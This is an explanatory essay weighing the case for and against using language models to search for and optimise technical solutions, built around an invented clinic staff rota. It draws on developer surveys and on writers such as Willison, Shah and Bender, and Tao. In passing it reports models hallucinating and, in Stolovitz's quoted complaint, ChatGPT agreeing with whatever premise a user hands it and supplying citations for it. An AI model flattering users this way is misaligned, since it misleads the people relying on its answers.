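# Using language models to search for and optimise technical solutions: the case for and against relying on them

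## What it means to search for technical solutions with a language model

Searching for a technical solution with a language model means describing a problem to the model, usually in ordinary words, and asking what would solve it. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The problem might be software that crashes, an alloy that cracks or a timetable with clashes. Most people still take such problems to a search engine, a manual, an online forum or a colleague, but many now ask a model as well.

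### Where an answer comes from

A search engine copies web pages in advance, indexes them, and returns a ranked list of those that best match a query. The ranking depends on how well a page fits the query and on signs of its standing, such as how many other pages link to it. The engine does not solve the problem itself, so the searcher opens a few pages, written by different people for different purposes and at different dates, and decides whom to believe. The results depend heavily on the wording of the query. Modern engines match on meaning as well as spelling, which helps, but a person who doesn't know the technical term for a problem still tends to find pages by other people who don't know it either.

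A manual comes from the people who made a tool or know it well, so it is usually the best authority on the version it describes. However, it is difficult to know which manual to consult.

On a question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow, which programmers have used since 2008, one person describes a problem and others reply. Readers vote on the replies and correct them in comments, so anyone who finds an old answer can see how others judged it. New questions may wait hours for a reply or never get one.

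A language model normally writes a new answer to each question instead of copying out a stored page. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers in a neural network until it predicts well how a text will continue, and further training steers it towards useful replies. The model produces a reply one fragment at a time, each fragment depending on the question and on the reply so far. The reply can therefore fit the asker's situation more closely than any page on the web does, but it can also contain a hallucination, a fluent statement that refers to something false or non-existent, such as a setting that the software has never had.

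Whether a language model searches before answering affects how current the answer is and how easily the reader can check it. Without a search, the answer comes from training alone, so it cannot reflect anything that happened after the training data ends. It also gives the reader no retrieved source to check, and if the model lists references from memory, some may not exist. With a search, the software around the model sends queries to a search engine or a set of documents and adds the retrieved text to the model's input. The model then writes its reply from that text, usually with links. Such an answer can be current, and the reader can follow the links, but the page may be mistaken, the model may misreport it, or the link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it. Many products search for some questions and not for others, and a hurried user may not notice whether the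 model searched.

### A staff rota

In an invented example, the manager of a small clinic must draw up a rota for the next fourteen days for eight staff, four of them registered nurses. Each day has an early and a late shift, and every shift needs at least two people, including a registered nurse. Nobody may work twice in a day, follow a late shift with an early one the next morning, or work more than five shifts a week. Staff would also like a fair share of free weekends. The manager does all this by hand in a spreadsheet, which takes most of an afternoon, and has to revise the rota when somebody asks for leave.

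The manager does not know that this is a standard constraint-satisfaction problem. That is the mathematicians' name for a problem with a set of unknowns, a list of values that each may take, and rules that the combination must obey. Here, let x(p, d, s) be 1 if person p works shift s on day d, and 0 if not. Eight people, fourteen days and two shifts make 224 unknowns, and the clinic's rules turn into short inequalities:

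- For every shift, the sum of x over all eight people is at least 2.
- For every shift, the sum of x over the four registered nurses is at least 1.
- For every person and day, x(p, d, early) + x(p, d, late) ≤ 1.
- For every person and day, x(p, d, late) + x(p, d+1, early) ≤ 1.
- For every person and week, the sum of x is at most 5.

Fair weekends are a different sort of demand because they require making a quantity as small as possible, such as the gap between the most and the fewest weekend shifts that anyone works. Researchers have studied the hospital version of this problem since the 1970s. No known method solves every large case quickly, but a free solver such as Google's OR-Tools, a program that searches for values of the unknowns that satisfy a set of rules, should deal with a clinic of this size in seconds. Its documentation includes a worked example on scheduling nurses, though the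 manager has no reason to open it.

The solution space of a problem is every candidate solution someone could try, including those they have never heard of. For the manager, it includes every way to fill in the grid. Each person works early, works late or stays at home each day, so there are 3¹¹² ways, about 10⁵³, and nearly all of them break a rule. The solution space also includes methods of making the rota, such as the spreadsheet, last month's rota with a few changes, a paid scheduling service, letting staff swap shifts among themselves, and the solver.

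A candidate is a proposed solution, before anyone has established whether it works. It could be a finished grid a model has written out directly, or a short script that calls a solver. A check is any test of a candidate that does not rely on the model's own claim that it works. For the grid, the manager can count down the columns, which takes ten minutes, or write a few spreadsheet formulas to do the same. A model's statement that the rota obeys every rule is not a check, however confident it sounds. Many models can now run programs as well as write them. If a model runs a program that counts the shifts, the printed result is a check, provided the program counts the right things.

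Even a good check has limits. Counting can show that the rota follows the rules the manager wrote down, but not that the manager forgot a rule, that another rota would have been fairer, or that a different method would have been faster. A solver can sometimes prove that no other rota scores better, though.

### Finding, choosing and optimising

People use models in this territory for three rather different jobs, and a single conversation can drift from one to the next.

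Sometimes a solution already exists and the person lacks only its name. The manager describes the rota and asks what this kind of problem is called and what tools deal with it. A web search for "staff rota" may well bring up templates and paid services before anything that mentions the word "constraint". If the model's reply links the description to constraint solvers, the hard part is done, and the manager can easily check the claim by looking up the names in documentation that other people wrote. The reply may also recommend a package, which is reusable code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry such as PyPI (for the language Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can look up whether that package exists.

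Choosing among known options is harder to check. Suppose the manager is deciding between a paid service, a solver and a better spreadsheet. The right choice depends on the clinic's budget, how often the rules change, and whether anyone on staff could fix a broken script. A model can set out these considerations and recommend an option, but no quick test shows whether the recommendation is right. Six months later, the manager may know how well the chosen option worked, but not how the others would have done.

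The remaining job is optimising, which means trying to improve a candidate that already works. The manager has a script that produces valid rotas, asks the model to change it so that weekends are shared more evenly, runs it, reports the result and asks again. This needs a score, here the gap in weekend shifts, and a baseline from a simpler method to compare against, such as last month's handmade rota. Program search can run this loop without the manager. A model writes many programs, a scorer ranks them, and the model receives the best ones to change further. The quality of the result then depends heavily on the score. A rota with perfectly even weekends might still give one person every Monday late shift, and a score based only on weekends would not reflect that.

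### What people do now

The most regular figures on how people look for technical answers come from Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers, which more than 30,000 people took in 2026. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, 83% of the 16,664 who answered the question look for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI, so many do both. The two categories also overlap because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Respondents use AI mostly for familiar work. While 67% generate code with it in areas they know and 61% debug with it, only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. For specific answers, 72% turn to colleagues, 63% to the code itself and 60% to the documentation.

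Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) includes a question on how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) in their work. It received 14,304 answers, from fewer than half of the survey's participants.

| Answer, in short | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it if checking is easy | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| Trust it widely, except for big decisions at work | 2,329 | 16.3% |
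| Trust it only where little is at stake | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Distrust it for most of their work | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it widely, big decisions at work included | 949 | 6.6% |
| Unsure, or no use of AI | 74 | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust, however limited, and reports that more than 87% have "some level of trust", which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) measured trust in the accuracy of AI tools, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In that survey, 33% trusted the tools and 46% distrusted them. A programmer who distrusts a model's accuracy, and therefore tests everything it produces, would have been among the 46% in 2025 but could reasonably have picked the top row of the table in 2026 and been counted in the 87%.

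The source of the 31% is unclear. The 2025 results page has 33%, and Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) has 29%. The company did publish a 31% in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), but that was the share who *distrusted* AI accuracy in 2024, so somebody may have picked up the wrong number. The question had also changed before. Stack Overflow acknowledges in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that it added a neutral option in 2025.

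The question on general attitude to AI tools is a better guide to the trend, because its answer options changed much less. Favourable answers rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, and unfavourable ones from 20.4% to 21.5%. The main change was within the favourable group, where the share answering "very favorable" rose from 22.9% to 31.6%.

These figures describe people who use Stack Overflow and chose to answer. The company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the respondents are not a random sample of developers. The survey does not cover clinic managers. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses its archive of answers for improving AI, sells companies a system for storing their own knowledge, and loses visitors to chatbots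 (64% of respondents now come less often for simple questions). It has also used low trust in AI in its marketing as an argument for "human-curated knowledge". This interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but it is a reason to read the answer table before the headline. The same applies to another 2026 result, that 93% of 13,945 respondents think it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources.

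In a smaller survey in March on how developers learn, Stack Overflow (2026) found that only 1% relied on AI alone; 58% combined it with technical documentation and 54% with other online resources. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people published in November, found that most check model-written code by running it and looking at the output (73.3%) or tracing the logic in their heads (66.4%). Only 26.7% use unit tests, which are small programs that test one piece of code at a time, and only 25.0% read every line before running it. Many of the 48% who trust output that they can easily verify may therefore verify it only by running the code once and seeing that the result looks fine.

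### Three views and five questions

People disagree about how far the clinic manager, or anyone in a similar position, should rely on the model. Some would have the manager start with the model and rely on it heavily, because it accepts a plain description and covers more fields than any colleague could. Others would send the manager to the sources and to people who have built rotas before, because a fluent answer can hide errors and gaps. A middle view is to take suggestions from a model freely but act on them only where they can be checked. On that view, the manager may use a rota the model wrote after counting the shifts, but should not buy a scheduling service on the model's recommendation alone.

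The disagreement is largely about five questions of fact. Do models help people in fields they don't know, like the manager who doesn't know constraint solving? Are the answers better or worse than those the same person would get from a search engine, a forum or the documentation? Does asking a model widen or narrow the range of options people consider? How often is a plausible answer wrong without anybody noticing? How well do models improve a solution when a program scores each attempt?

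## The case for relying on models to find solutions

People who think the clinic manager should ask a model first argue mainly that solutions are hard to find. They say that somebody has already solved most technical problems, but the person with the problem has never heard the solution's name, and a model is the quickest way to find it.

### The vocabulary problem

A keyword search works only if the searcher picks a word that somebody else also picked. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. In simulations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word for each thing failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

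The two figures are closely related. Suppose that a share p₁ of people use one name for a thing, p₂ another, and so on. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, and if the designer chooses a name the same way, a user's word fails to match it with probability one minus that sum. In an invented example, 30% of managers call their problem "staff rota", 20% "shift schedule", 15% each "roster" and "timetable", and 10% each "work plan" and "duty list". The squares add up to 0.195, so two managers would agree less than one time in five, even with only six names to choose from.

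Furnas and colleagues proposed unlimited aliasing, which means accepting every name that people use for a thing. In the invented example, a page listed only under "staff rota" reaches 30% of searchers, one listed under the three most common names reaches 65%, and one listed under all six reaches everyone. Long lists of aliases could raise success rates three- to fivefold, according to a passage of the paper that Patrick Durusau quotes on the blog *Another Word For It*.

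None of the six names is "constraint satisfaction". The calculation assumes that the searcher and the writer choose from the same set of names, but the manager and the writer of a solver's manual do not, so their chance of choosing the same name is close to zero.

Defenders of models say they provide something like the alias list that Furnas and colleagues wanted, without anyone having to compile it. The training text contains many descriptions of the same kind of problem, some of them close to its technical name. A reply to "eight staff, two shifts a day, always one registered nurse" can therefore contain the words "nurse scheduling" and "constraint solver". The manager also doesn't have to reduce the problem to three words first. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, Guan and Wang (2025) had five students research unfamiliar topics with Bing and with its chat-based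 version, Copilot. Two students began by pasting the entire task description into Copilot. Another said that for a subject you know nothing about, "At least AI gives you a starting point." Trials would be needed to show whether novices then do better work.

Search engines that match on meaning can connect "rota" with "roster", but a manual for a constraint solver means something quite different from a request for a rota.

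### From *Rethinking Search* to search-backed answers

About eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, four researchers at Google wrote in *Rethinking Search* that people with a question want to talk to an expert but often settle for a search engine's ranked list (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). They proposed dropping the search engine's index and training a single model on the whole collection of documents. That model would answer questions, retrieve documents and summarise them.

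Their example was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant pages with snippets. A language model of the time returned a focused answer, with nothing to show where it came from or how complete it was. The system they envisioned would draw on authoritative documents, link to its sources, and set out the evidence on both sides in language the reader understands.

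Metzler and colleagues called the language models of the time "dilettantes", prone to hallucinating and unable to support a statement by pointing to a document. They attributed these faults to training, which taught a model how words relate to one another but not which document an assertion came from. They described their paper as a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product.

Products have since come much closer to the goal by letting the model use the index instead of replacing the index with a model. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes how the model searches, works through the results and then decides what to search for next. To rank British supermarkets by how upmarket they are, it ran 7 searches and consulted 27 web addresses in about a minute. Willison had long accepted the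 advice not to use chatbots as search engines, but he dropped it in this post. He found that the model almost always did better than he would have by hand in the same time, mainly because it was faster, though he also called it "not entirely trustworthy".

Models have also begun to choose which websites to search. Willison (2026) reports figures from the tracking company Promptwatch showing that, among the prompts it monitors, the share of ChatGPT's search queries restricted to a particular website rose from below 0.5% to 16–17% in August 2026. A manager who doesn't know which manual to open would benefit from a model that goes straight to the right one.

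### Fitting the answer and asking again

A model can write a scheduling script for a clinic with eight staff and a limit of five shifts a week, whereas a page on hospital scheduling is written for hospitals. Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, recommends asking for options at the start of a project, with a working example of each. A developer might request several JavaScript libraries for drag-and-drop, each with a small demonstration, and then try them instead of reading about them.

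People often notice a requirement only when they see a solution that fails to meet it. The manager may not think to mention that one nurse never works Tuesdays until a rota puts her on a Tuesday. Willison's post records a similar process, in which he took seven messages to build a web page listing the history of his small online tools. The first script cut web addresses short, he changed his mind about what to collect, the page lumped several entries together, and he twice changed the order of the list. The session lasted just over 17 minutes and cost 61 cents. On a forum, he would have had to wait for a stranger's reply after most of those messages.

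Faster testing also makes less promising ideas worth trying. If a method would save 20 hours and testing it takes 4, the test saves time on average only when the method has more than a 1 in 5 chance of working. If the test takes 15 minutes, the threshold falls to 1 in 80. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's forum, reports that the mathematician told a conference in March 2026 that easier exploration lets him try "crazier things". Tao said that in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes", and that a literature search which once took hours or weeks can take minutes. OpenAI sells the models in question, so it had an obvious reason to publicise his remarks. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026), a review of 39 studies published up to December 2024, lists less searching for code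 among the gains commonly reported for programmers, and over-reliance among the risks.

### Methods from fields that do not read each other

The most ambitious version of the case concerns solutions that exist in another discipline. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, argues that an exact method for a problem often exists in a distant field but that "few people know both fields". His main example comes from statistics. To compare two explanations of the same data, a statistician can calculate the evidence for each:

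Z = ∫ P(data | θ) P(θ) dθ

This is the probability of the data averaged over all values of the explanation's unknown quantities, θ. Biologists use it to compare possible evolutionary trees. They generally estimate it by random sampling, and the error bars are also estimates.

Particle physicists calculate how particles scatter using algorithms that reduce thousands or even millions of integrals to a small set, from which the rest follow. The evidence for many statistical models of count data is an integral of the same mathematical form, and Schwartz writes that these algorithms can give it as an exact fraction, without sampling. Biologists who compare evolutionary trees have little reason to read about particle physics, so they may not know of these algorithms.

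Another of his examples is a pollution reading close to a legal limit, where rounding errors in a long prescribed calculation could decide the result. Interval arithmetic, a technique from numerical analysis, carries a proven margin of error through every step. If the final range lies wholly on one side of the limit, the exact result does too.

*BootLoops* is a collection of programs for such calculations, which a language model runs and extends while a person sets the targets. Schwartz describes them as "tools that people would use if they knew of them", which is the vocabulary problem between whole disciplines. He used Anthropic's Claude, and the particle-physics work alone required about a hundred new programs. The programs compute every number, so no result depends on the model's arithmetic or judgment. The results in *BootLoops* itself are for particle-physics integrals and one well-known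 integral from mathematics. Schwartz describes calculations for biology, statistics and regulation but reports no results from them, so the paper is better evidence that the methods apply in other fields than that biologists benefit from them.

Models can also help in a more modest way, by searching the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model searches by the core concepts of a question rather than its wording, and so finds connections between disciplines that use different terms. The paper also reports that the model contributes helpful ideas when an expert guides it.

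### The faults of older sources

Language models make errors, but the forum threads and manuals a manager would otherwise use have faults too. Metzler and colleagues complain that question-and-answer sites cover only a small fraction of possible questions and mix good contributors with bad ones. Guan and Wang cite a 2014 finding by Hassan Awadallah and colleagues that nearly half of all web searches go unanswered. An old forum answer can also stay online, with its votes, long after the software it describes has changed.

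Official documentation can also fail to answer a question. When Willison published his page of tools, using a configuration that Claude had written, he noticed two processes deploying the site at once. He stopped using the model and read GitHub's documentation, but the page he found did not answer his question. He solved the problem by guessing that a setting was wrong. The example is also evidence against relying on the model, since its configuration had left the old process running.

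The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether models or answer sites are better. Metzler and colleagues name the faults of answer sites without measuring how often they mislead people, so a model with known faults could still be better or worse than a forum.

Models also depend on the older sources, because they learn from the same pages and search them. Willison quotes the digital-literacy specialist Mike Caulfield on Google's AI mode, which sometimes gave a wrong answer about a photograph because it had correctly summarised misinformation online. He also quotes Anthropic's engineers, whose early research agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. A model that repeats a forum answer may also leave out the answer's date and the complaints beneath it.

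### What has to be true

All of these arguments depend on the empirical premises that the model's suggestions include the right option and that the user can recognise it. If the model lists the right option with probability a, and the user then recognises it with probability r, the user ends up with it with probability a × r. For example, if the model lists it 90% of the time and the user recognises it half of those times, the user ends up with the right option 45% of the time.

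The points about vocabulary and distant fields mainly concern a, the chance that a reply includes the right option. Asking again helps there as well, but less than it would if replies were independent, when at least one of n replies would include the right option with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Replies from the same model are not independent because they share the same training, and an option missing from that training can be missing every time. In March 2025 Willison warned that models would not suggest newer libraries. He usually didn't mind, since he preferred old and stable ones, and he researched recent ones himself. A search-backed answer can include newer options if the search finds them.

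Recognising a solution depends more on the user. *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) describes recognition as easy for experts, who can readily tell whether a page contains the answer they need and are often looking for something they have found before. The manager has neither advantage. Even Schwartz, a committed user of models, insists on expertise. In *Vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website, he reports that Claude helped produce a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. He writes that "there is no going back", but he also found the model sloppy enough that only a specialist could judge its accuracy.

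A model may make recognition harder by supporting whatever the user already believes. The writer Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison also quotes, finds that models reliably turn up papers he has missed, but that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations for it. A manager who asks whether a paid scheduling service is a sensible choice may therefore be told that it is, with references to support the answer.

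Advocates deal with this mostly by adding checks. Willison tells programmers that they must test code themselves, and Tao wants mathematicians to use Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. The manager can check a finished rota by counting the shifts, but still has to recognise whether a solver or a paid service is the better option.

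## The case for searching sources and consulting people instead

Advocates of models leave it to the user to recognise a good solution. Defenders of search engines, manuals and forums say people learn to do that by comparing several sources. A clinic manager who spends an hour reading about rotas may find fewer options than a model would list, but will have a better idea of how to judge them.

### The reply to *Rethinking Search*

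In *Situating Search* (2022), the information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender criticised a proposal by Metzler and colleagues for a single model that answers questions as an expert would. The paper appeared eight months before ChatGPT.

Their technical criticism was that a model that learns only to predict words cannot reason, and gets sums and dates right only when it happens to put the right strings together. This is much less convincing now that models solve mathematical problems far harder than sums. The rest of their case doesn't depend on how good models are. In a later newsletter, *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, Bender (2024) wrote that even a chatbot that could reliably get the right answer would be "a terrible technology for information access".

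Shah and Bender argue that people search for many purposes besides getting an answer. They borrow a classification with four either-or choices: a person may be searching for a known thing or scanning a list, may want to select something or to learn, may be able to specify the target or only to recognise it, and may want the information itself or a description of it. These choices give 16 kinds of search, to which Shah and Bender match 20 common search intentions. By their matching, which they call subjective, only 5 of the 20 belong to the kind that a question-answering model seems to serve well, where people can say exactly what they are looking for. The other 15 include learning about a field, comparing options and finding further ones.

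One of their examples is a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. A model might blend several of these into one paragraph and link to one or two. Even if the paragraph is accurate, the tenant doesn't see the range of organisations and so can't learn what the options are.

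A list of search results can also reveal a question that the searcher didn't know to ask. In the United States, a patient's hospital or insurance plan determines which 24-hour advice nurse they may call. Someone who doesn't know this may still notice that each result carries the name of a different hospital. According to the University of Washington's news service, a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time, only to reach a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong plan. A librarian would have asked about the plan first. Shah and Bender thought that a dialogue system would need "science-fiction level advances" to stand in for such a specialist, but a current model can ask the same question. It doesn't always do so, and the patient has no way of knowing when it has left the question out.

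Shah and Bender add in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) that some effort, which they call "friction", is useful because it gives people a chance to question what they find and revise what they are asking. The clinic manager might begin by looking for a better template, read that hospitals treat rotas as a mathematical problem, and start looking for something else. At least one field experiment, *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), has found that people learned less well on average with ChatGPT than with Google Search.

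Shah and Bender's 2024 article also cites a study of 89 adults that points the other way. Among participants with low health literacy, a third found a suitable clinical trial when a conversational agent guided their search. None did with the ordinary search engine alone, and people who give up on a search don't learn from the effort. According to *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), Shah told a conference in March 2026 that AI systems should act as scaffolds that support learning instead of bypassing it.

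### Authors, dates and objections

Suppose a forum thread about scheduling software has a top answer from 2016 that recommends a package. In 2021, someone commented that nobody maintains it any more. Another person suggested a replacement, and a third argued that a spreadsheet would do for fewer than ten staff. Anyone who reads the thread can see how old the advice is and that competent people disagree. A language model trained on the thread might recommend the 2016 package, the replacement or the spreadsheet, in the same confident tone each time.

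Readers seem to want the arguments. Reading comments was the top activity on Stack Overflow, according to a 2025 page presenting the company's survey results to business leaders. The page is marketing, but the finding is plausible because corrections on the site appear in the comments.

An answer taken out of context can mislead. In October 2021, a user found that Google's summary of advice for helping someone after a seizure listed things the source page told readers *not* to do, because Google had copied the list without the words "Do not" above it. One click through to the University of Utah's page would have shown the correct advice. This was an ordinary search engine extracting text, so the case illustrates the danger of removing context but is not evidence of how often language models do the same.

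Consulting people is most useful for choices that no quick test can settle. Bender describes a medical search that returns links to a university hospital, two well-known health sites and an active patients' forum. She would want to verify any claim made on the forum, but calls the chance to meet people with the same condition "priceless". The manager's nearest equivalent is talking to someone at another clinic that bought the paid scheduling service two years ago, who can describe what happened when the price went up.

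Bender answers the objection that people can be wrong too by arguing that they are accountable for what they say and are known to have particular experience. This argument is stronger for a named colleague than for an anonymous forum user, although the forum user may also have a history of answers that others can judge.

### Fluency and trust

People who don't know something often hesitate or become vague in conversation. A language model can produce a polished paragraph whether or not its content is true, so polish is weak evidence of accuracy. Shah and Bender cite research suggesting that people trust a system more when it sounds conversational. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) notes that people still mistake generative AI for information retrieval, which could lead them to trust an answer generated without consulting sources as much as they would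 trust a document.

A direct answer can also endorse a mistake in the question. In 2021, Google responded to a search for the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender say that a system should challenge such a premise, because answering the question accepts it. Someone who asks which scheduling service is best for a small clinic assumes that the clinic needs one. Stolovitz's complaint that ChatGPT agrees with any premise suggests that language models can also accept such assumptions.

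Bender goes further and calls a system that is right 95% of the time "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right 50% of the time, because users trust it more and check it less. The 95% system is wrong a tenth as often, so it does more damage per question only if users miss its errors more than ten times as often. If they miss half of its errors, they accept a wrong answer 2.5% of the time, and the 50% system is safer only if they catch more than 95% of its errors. This could happen if the 50% system is so bad that everybody double-checks it. But the calculation leaves out that people also ask a reliable system more questions, and more important ones.

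Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (July 2026) makes a related argument about predictability, comparing AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. It argues that programmers know the limits of their older tools, while AI agents are faster but "more opaque, and less predictable". This supports consulting a manual, which describes one version of a tool and does not change. It is a weaker argument for web search, whose rankings also change without notice.

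### Stopping at the first answer that works

A model often returns a usable solution on the first attempt, which gives the person little reason to keep looking. They then miss better options because they never compared any.

Stopping at the first workable method can waste a lot of time. Suppose the manager could make the rota in many workable ways, each taking between 0 and 60 minutes a fortnight, with every length equally likely. The first workable method takes 30 minutes on average. The best of n methods takes 60/(n + 1) minutes on average, which is 20 minutes for two methods, 15 for three, 12 for four and 10 for five. Over the 26 fortnights of a year, comparing a second method saves 260 minutes, a third saves a further 130, a fourth 78 and a fifth 52. If it takes an hour to find and assess each method, the manager should compare four, because a fifth would save less than an hour over the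 year.

The same calculation also supports using models. If a model cuts that hour to 15 minutes, the manager should compare nine options. Willison's habit of asking for several options, each with a working example, follows this logic. The critics' argument therefore depends on their expectation that people will keep the time saved instead of using it to compare more options. People can also stop at the first search result, so the critics need evidence that models make this habit worse.

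### Whether the people are still there

Consulting a forum helps only if somebody answers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports that users posted 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, against 207,169 in March 2014. The count had already fallen to 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, so chatbots cannot be the only cause. The figures exclude deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

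Stack Overflow responds that people still use its knowledge but reach it in other ways. In a post of 29 October 2026 that Slashdot (2026) quotes, the company's senior vice-president of community calls the site a place to "challenge assumptions, compare approaches, and validate solutions". According to the post, developers report asking more advanced questions there. In Stack Overflow's survey, 16% of respondents said they visit more often to check the source of an AI's answer, a smaller share than in 2025.

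The company is hardly neutral, since it earns money from the archive and from advertising. It isn't opposed to models either, and the October post promotes a new site where AI agents exchange solutions. The volunteers who wrote the answers have been less enthusiastic. In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) followed contributors' reactions to the company's AI ventures amid a moderators' strike and vandalised content, and found disputes over attribution and payment.

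Forum threads with voted answers to old problems remain available, but new problems may never get one. Zaitsev, a practitioner quoted in Techzine, says people still need somewhere to discuss problems that nobody has solved before, for which a model can offer only "speculation and hallucinations". That is too strong for models that can run code and test a fix, but a model cannot test a fault that appears only on someone else's equipment.

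Solving a problem in a private chat also affects other people, who can't find the solution or correct it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, a researcher named Sharma points out that AI systems depend on new human data while "thinning the source that created them". This is a reason to publish solutions, but it doesn't help the manager decide where to find one now.

### Citations, alternatives and advertising

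The most direct reply to Shah and Bender is that models now search and link to their sources. Bender addressed this in 2024, arguing that a summary can still add or omit information, that omissions are hard to detect, and that people given a summary are less likely to read the pages. Shah and Bender are more cautious in their 2024 article. They accept that showing sources reduces the risk somewhat and call for user studies of how often people click through. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether the cited pages support the answer and whether people open them.

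Users can also ask for what a single answer leaves out. The manager could request five different approaches, the main objection to each, and the date of the newest source. This takes a minute or so and provides much of what a good thread offers. However, the manager has to think to ask, and the same model chooses both the approaches and the objections. The request is also less useful if the five approaches are variations on one idea.

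Search results aren't a neutral sample either, because companies pay for places near the top and others write pages to rank well. Shah and Bender acknowledge that existing search engines also fail their criteria, including that commercial interests should not be presented as objective information. Bender argues that changing a bad system doesn't necessarily improve it, especially if the change leaves the commercial interest in place. A model could spare the manager from reading vendors' pages, but it could also draw its answer from them without making this obvious.

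Shah and Bender do accept that some uses are promising. They consider programming a comparatively good use because running the code exposes many errors, though not security holes. Another is finding the name of something a person can describe but not recall, much like the manager's search for the name of the rota problem. An ordinary search will then confirm the name. They still question whether such uses justify the energy and poorly paid labour behind the models.

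## The case for using models only where answers can be checked

The two uses that Shah and Bender find promising both include a way to catch wrong answers. People who hold the middle view make this a rule and act on a model's suggestion only after checking it. The clinic manager can check a rota from a model or a colleague by counting the shifts, and the check works equally well however unreliable the source is.

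### Proposing and checking

Some answers take far longer to find than to check. Cook (2024) gives an extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second. An unreliable source of proposals does little harm when checking is this quick. *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, an essay from December 2022, lists tasks that suit a model despite its errors, starting with those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging.

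In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) distinguish a "blue team" that produces work from a "red team" that tests it. They consider it relatively safe to have a model look for errors in human work, but unsafe to rely on one for anything the red team, whether people or software, cannot verify. Tao says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* that the amount of AI one can use productively is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the output independently, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

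Willison (2025) argues in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* that programmers must both see the code do the right thing themselves and add an automated test that fails if somebody removes the change. In physics, Schwartz follows a similar principle by having programs, not the model, compute every number.

With a good check, people also don't need to know who made a proposal. According to an unofficial transcript of his 2026 keynote *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao describes a project on 22 million small questions about which laws of algebra imply which others. Volunteers and software settled them all in three months, and strangers could contribute because Lean verified the proofs. Older theorem-proving programs did about 95% of the work, so the project is stronger evidence for the value of checks than for that of language models.

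### When asking pays

A short calculation shows when the middle view recommends asking. It needs five quantities, with every cost in minutes:

- S is the cost of finding the answer oneself.
- c is the cost of asking the model and checking its suggestion.
- p is the chance that the suggestion is right.
- m is the chance that a wrong suggestion passes the check.
- L is the loss if it does.

Anyone who asks pays c. If the suggestion is right, they pay nothing more. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the check either catches it or misses it. When the check catches it, the person has to find the answer after all, at cost S. When the check misses it, they lose L. Asking therefore pays when

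c + (1 − p)[(1 − m)S + mL] < S

Suppose that asking the model and checking its answer take 10 minutes, the model is right 80% of the time, finding the answer oneself takes an hour, and acting on a wrong answer wastes ten hours. If the check misses one wrong answer in ten, the expected time is 10 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600) = 32.8 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without the model. The table gives three other cases. The numbers are illustrative.

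| Case | S | L | m | Expected cost of asking | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced person, good check | 60 | 600 | 0.1 | 32.8 | Yes |
| Experienced person, weak check | 60 | 600 | 0.5 | 76 | No |
| Newcomer, weak check, moderate loss | 300 | 600 | 0.5 | 100 | Yes |
| Newcomer, weak check, heavy loss | 300 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 540 | No |

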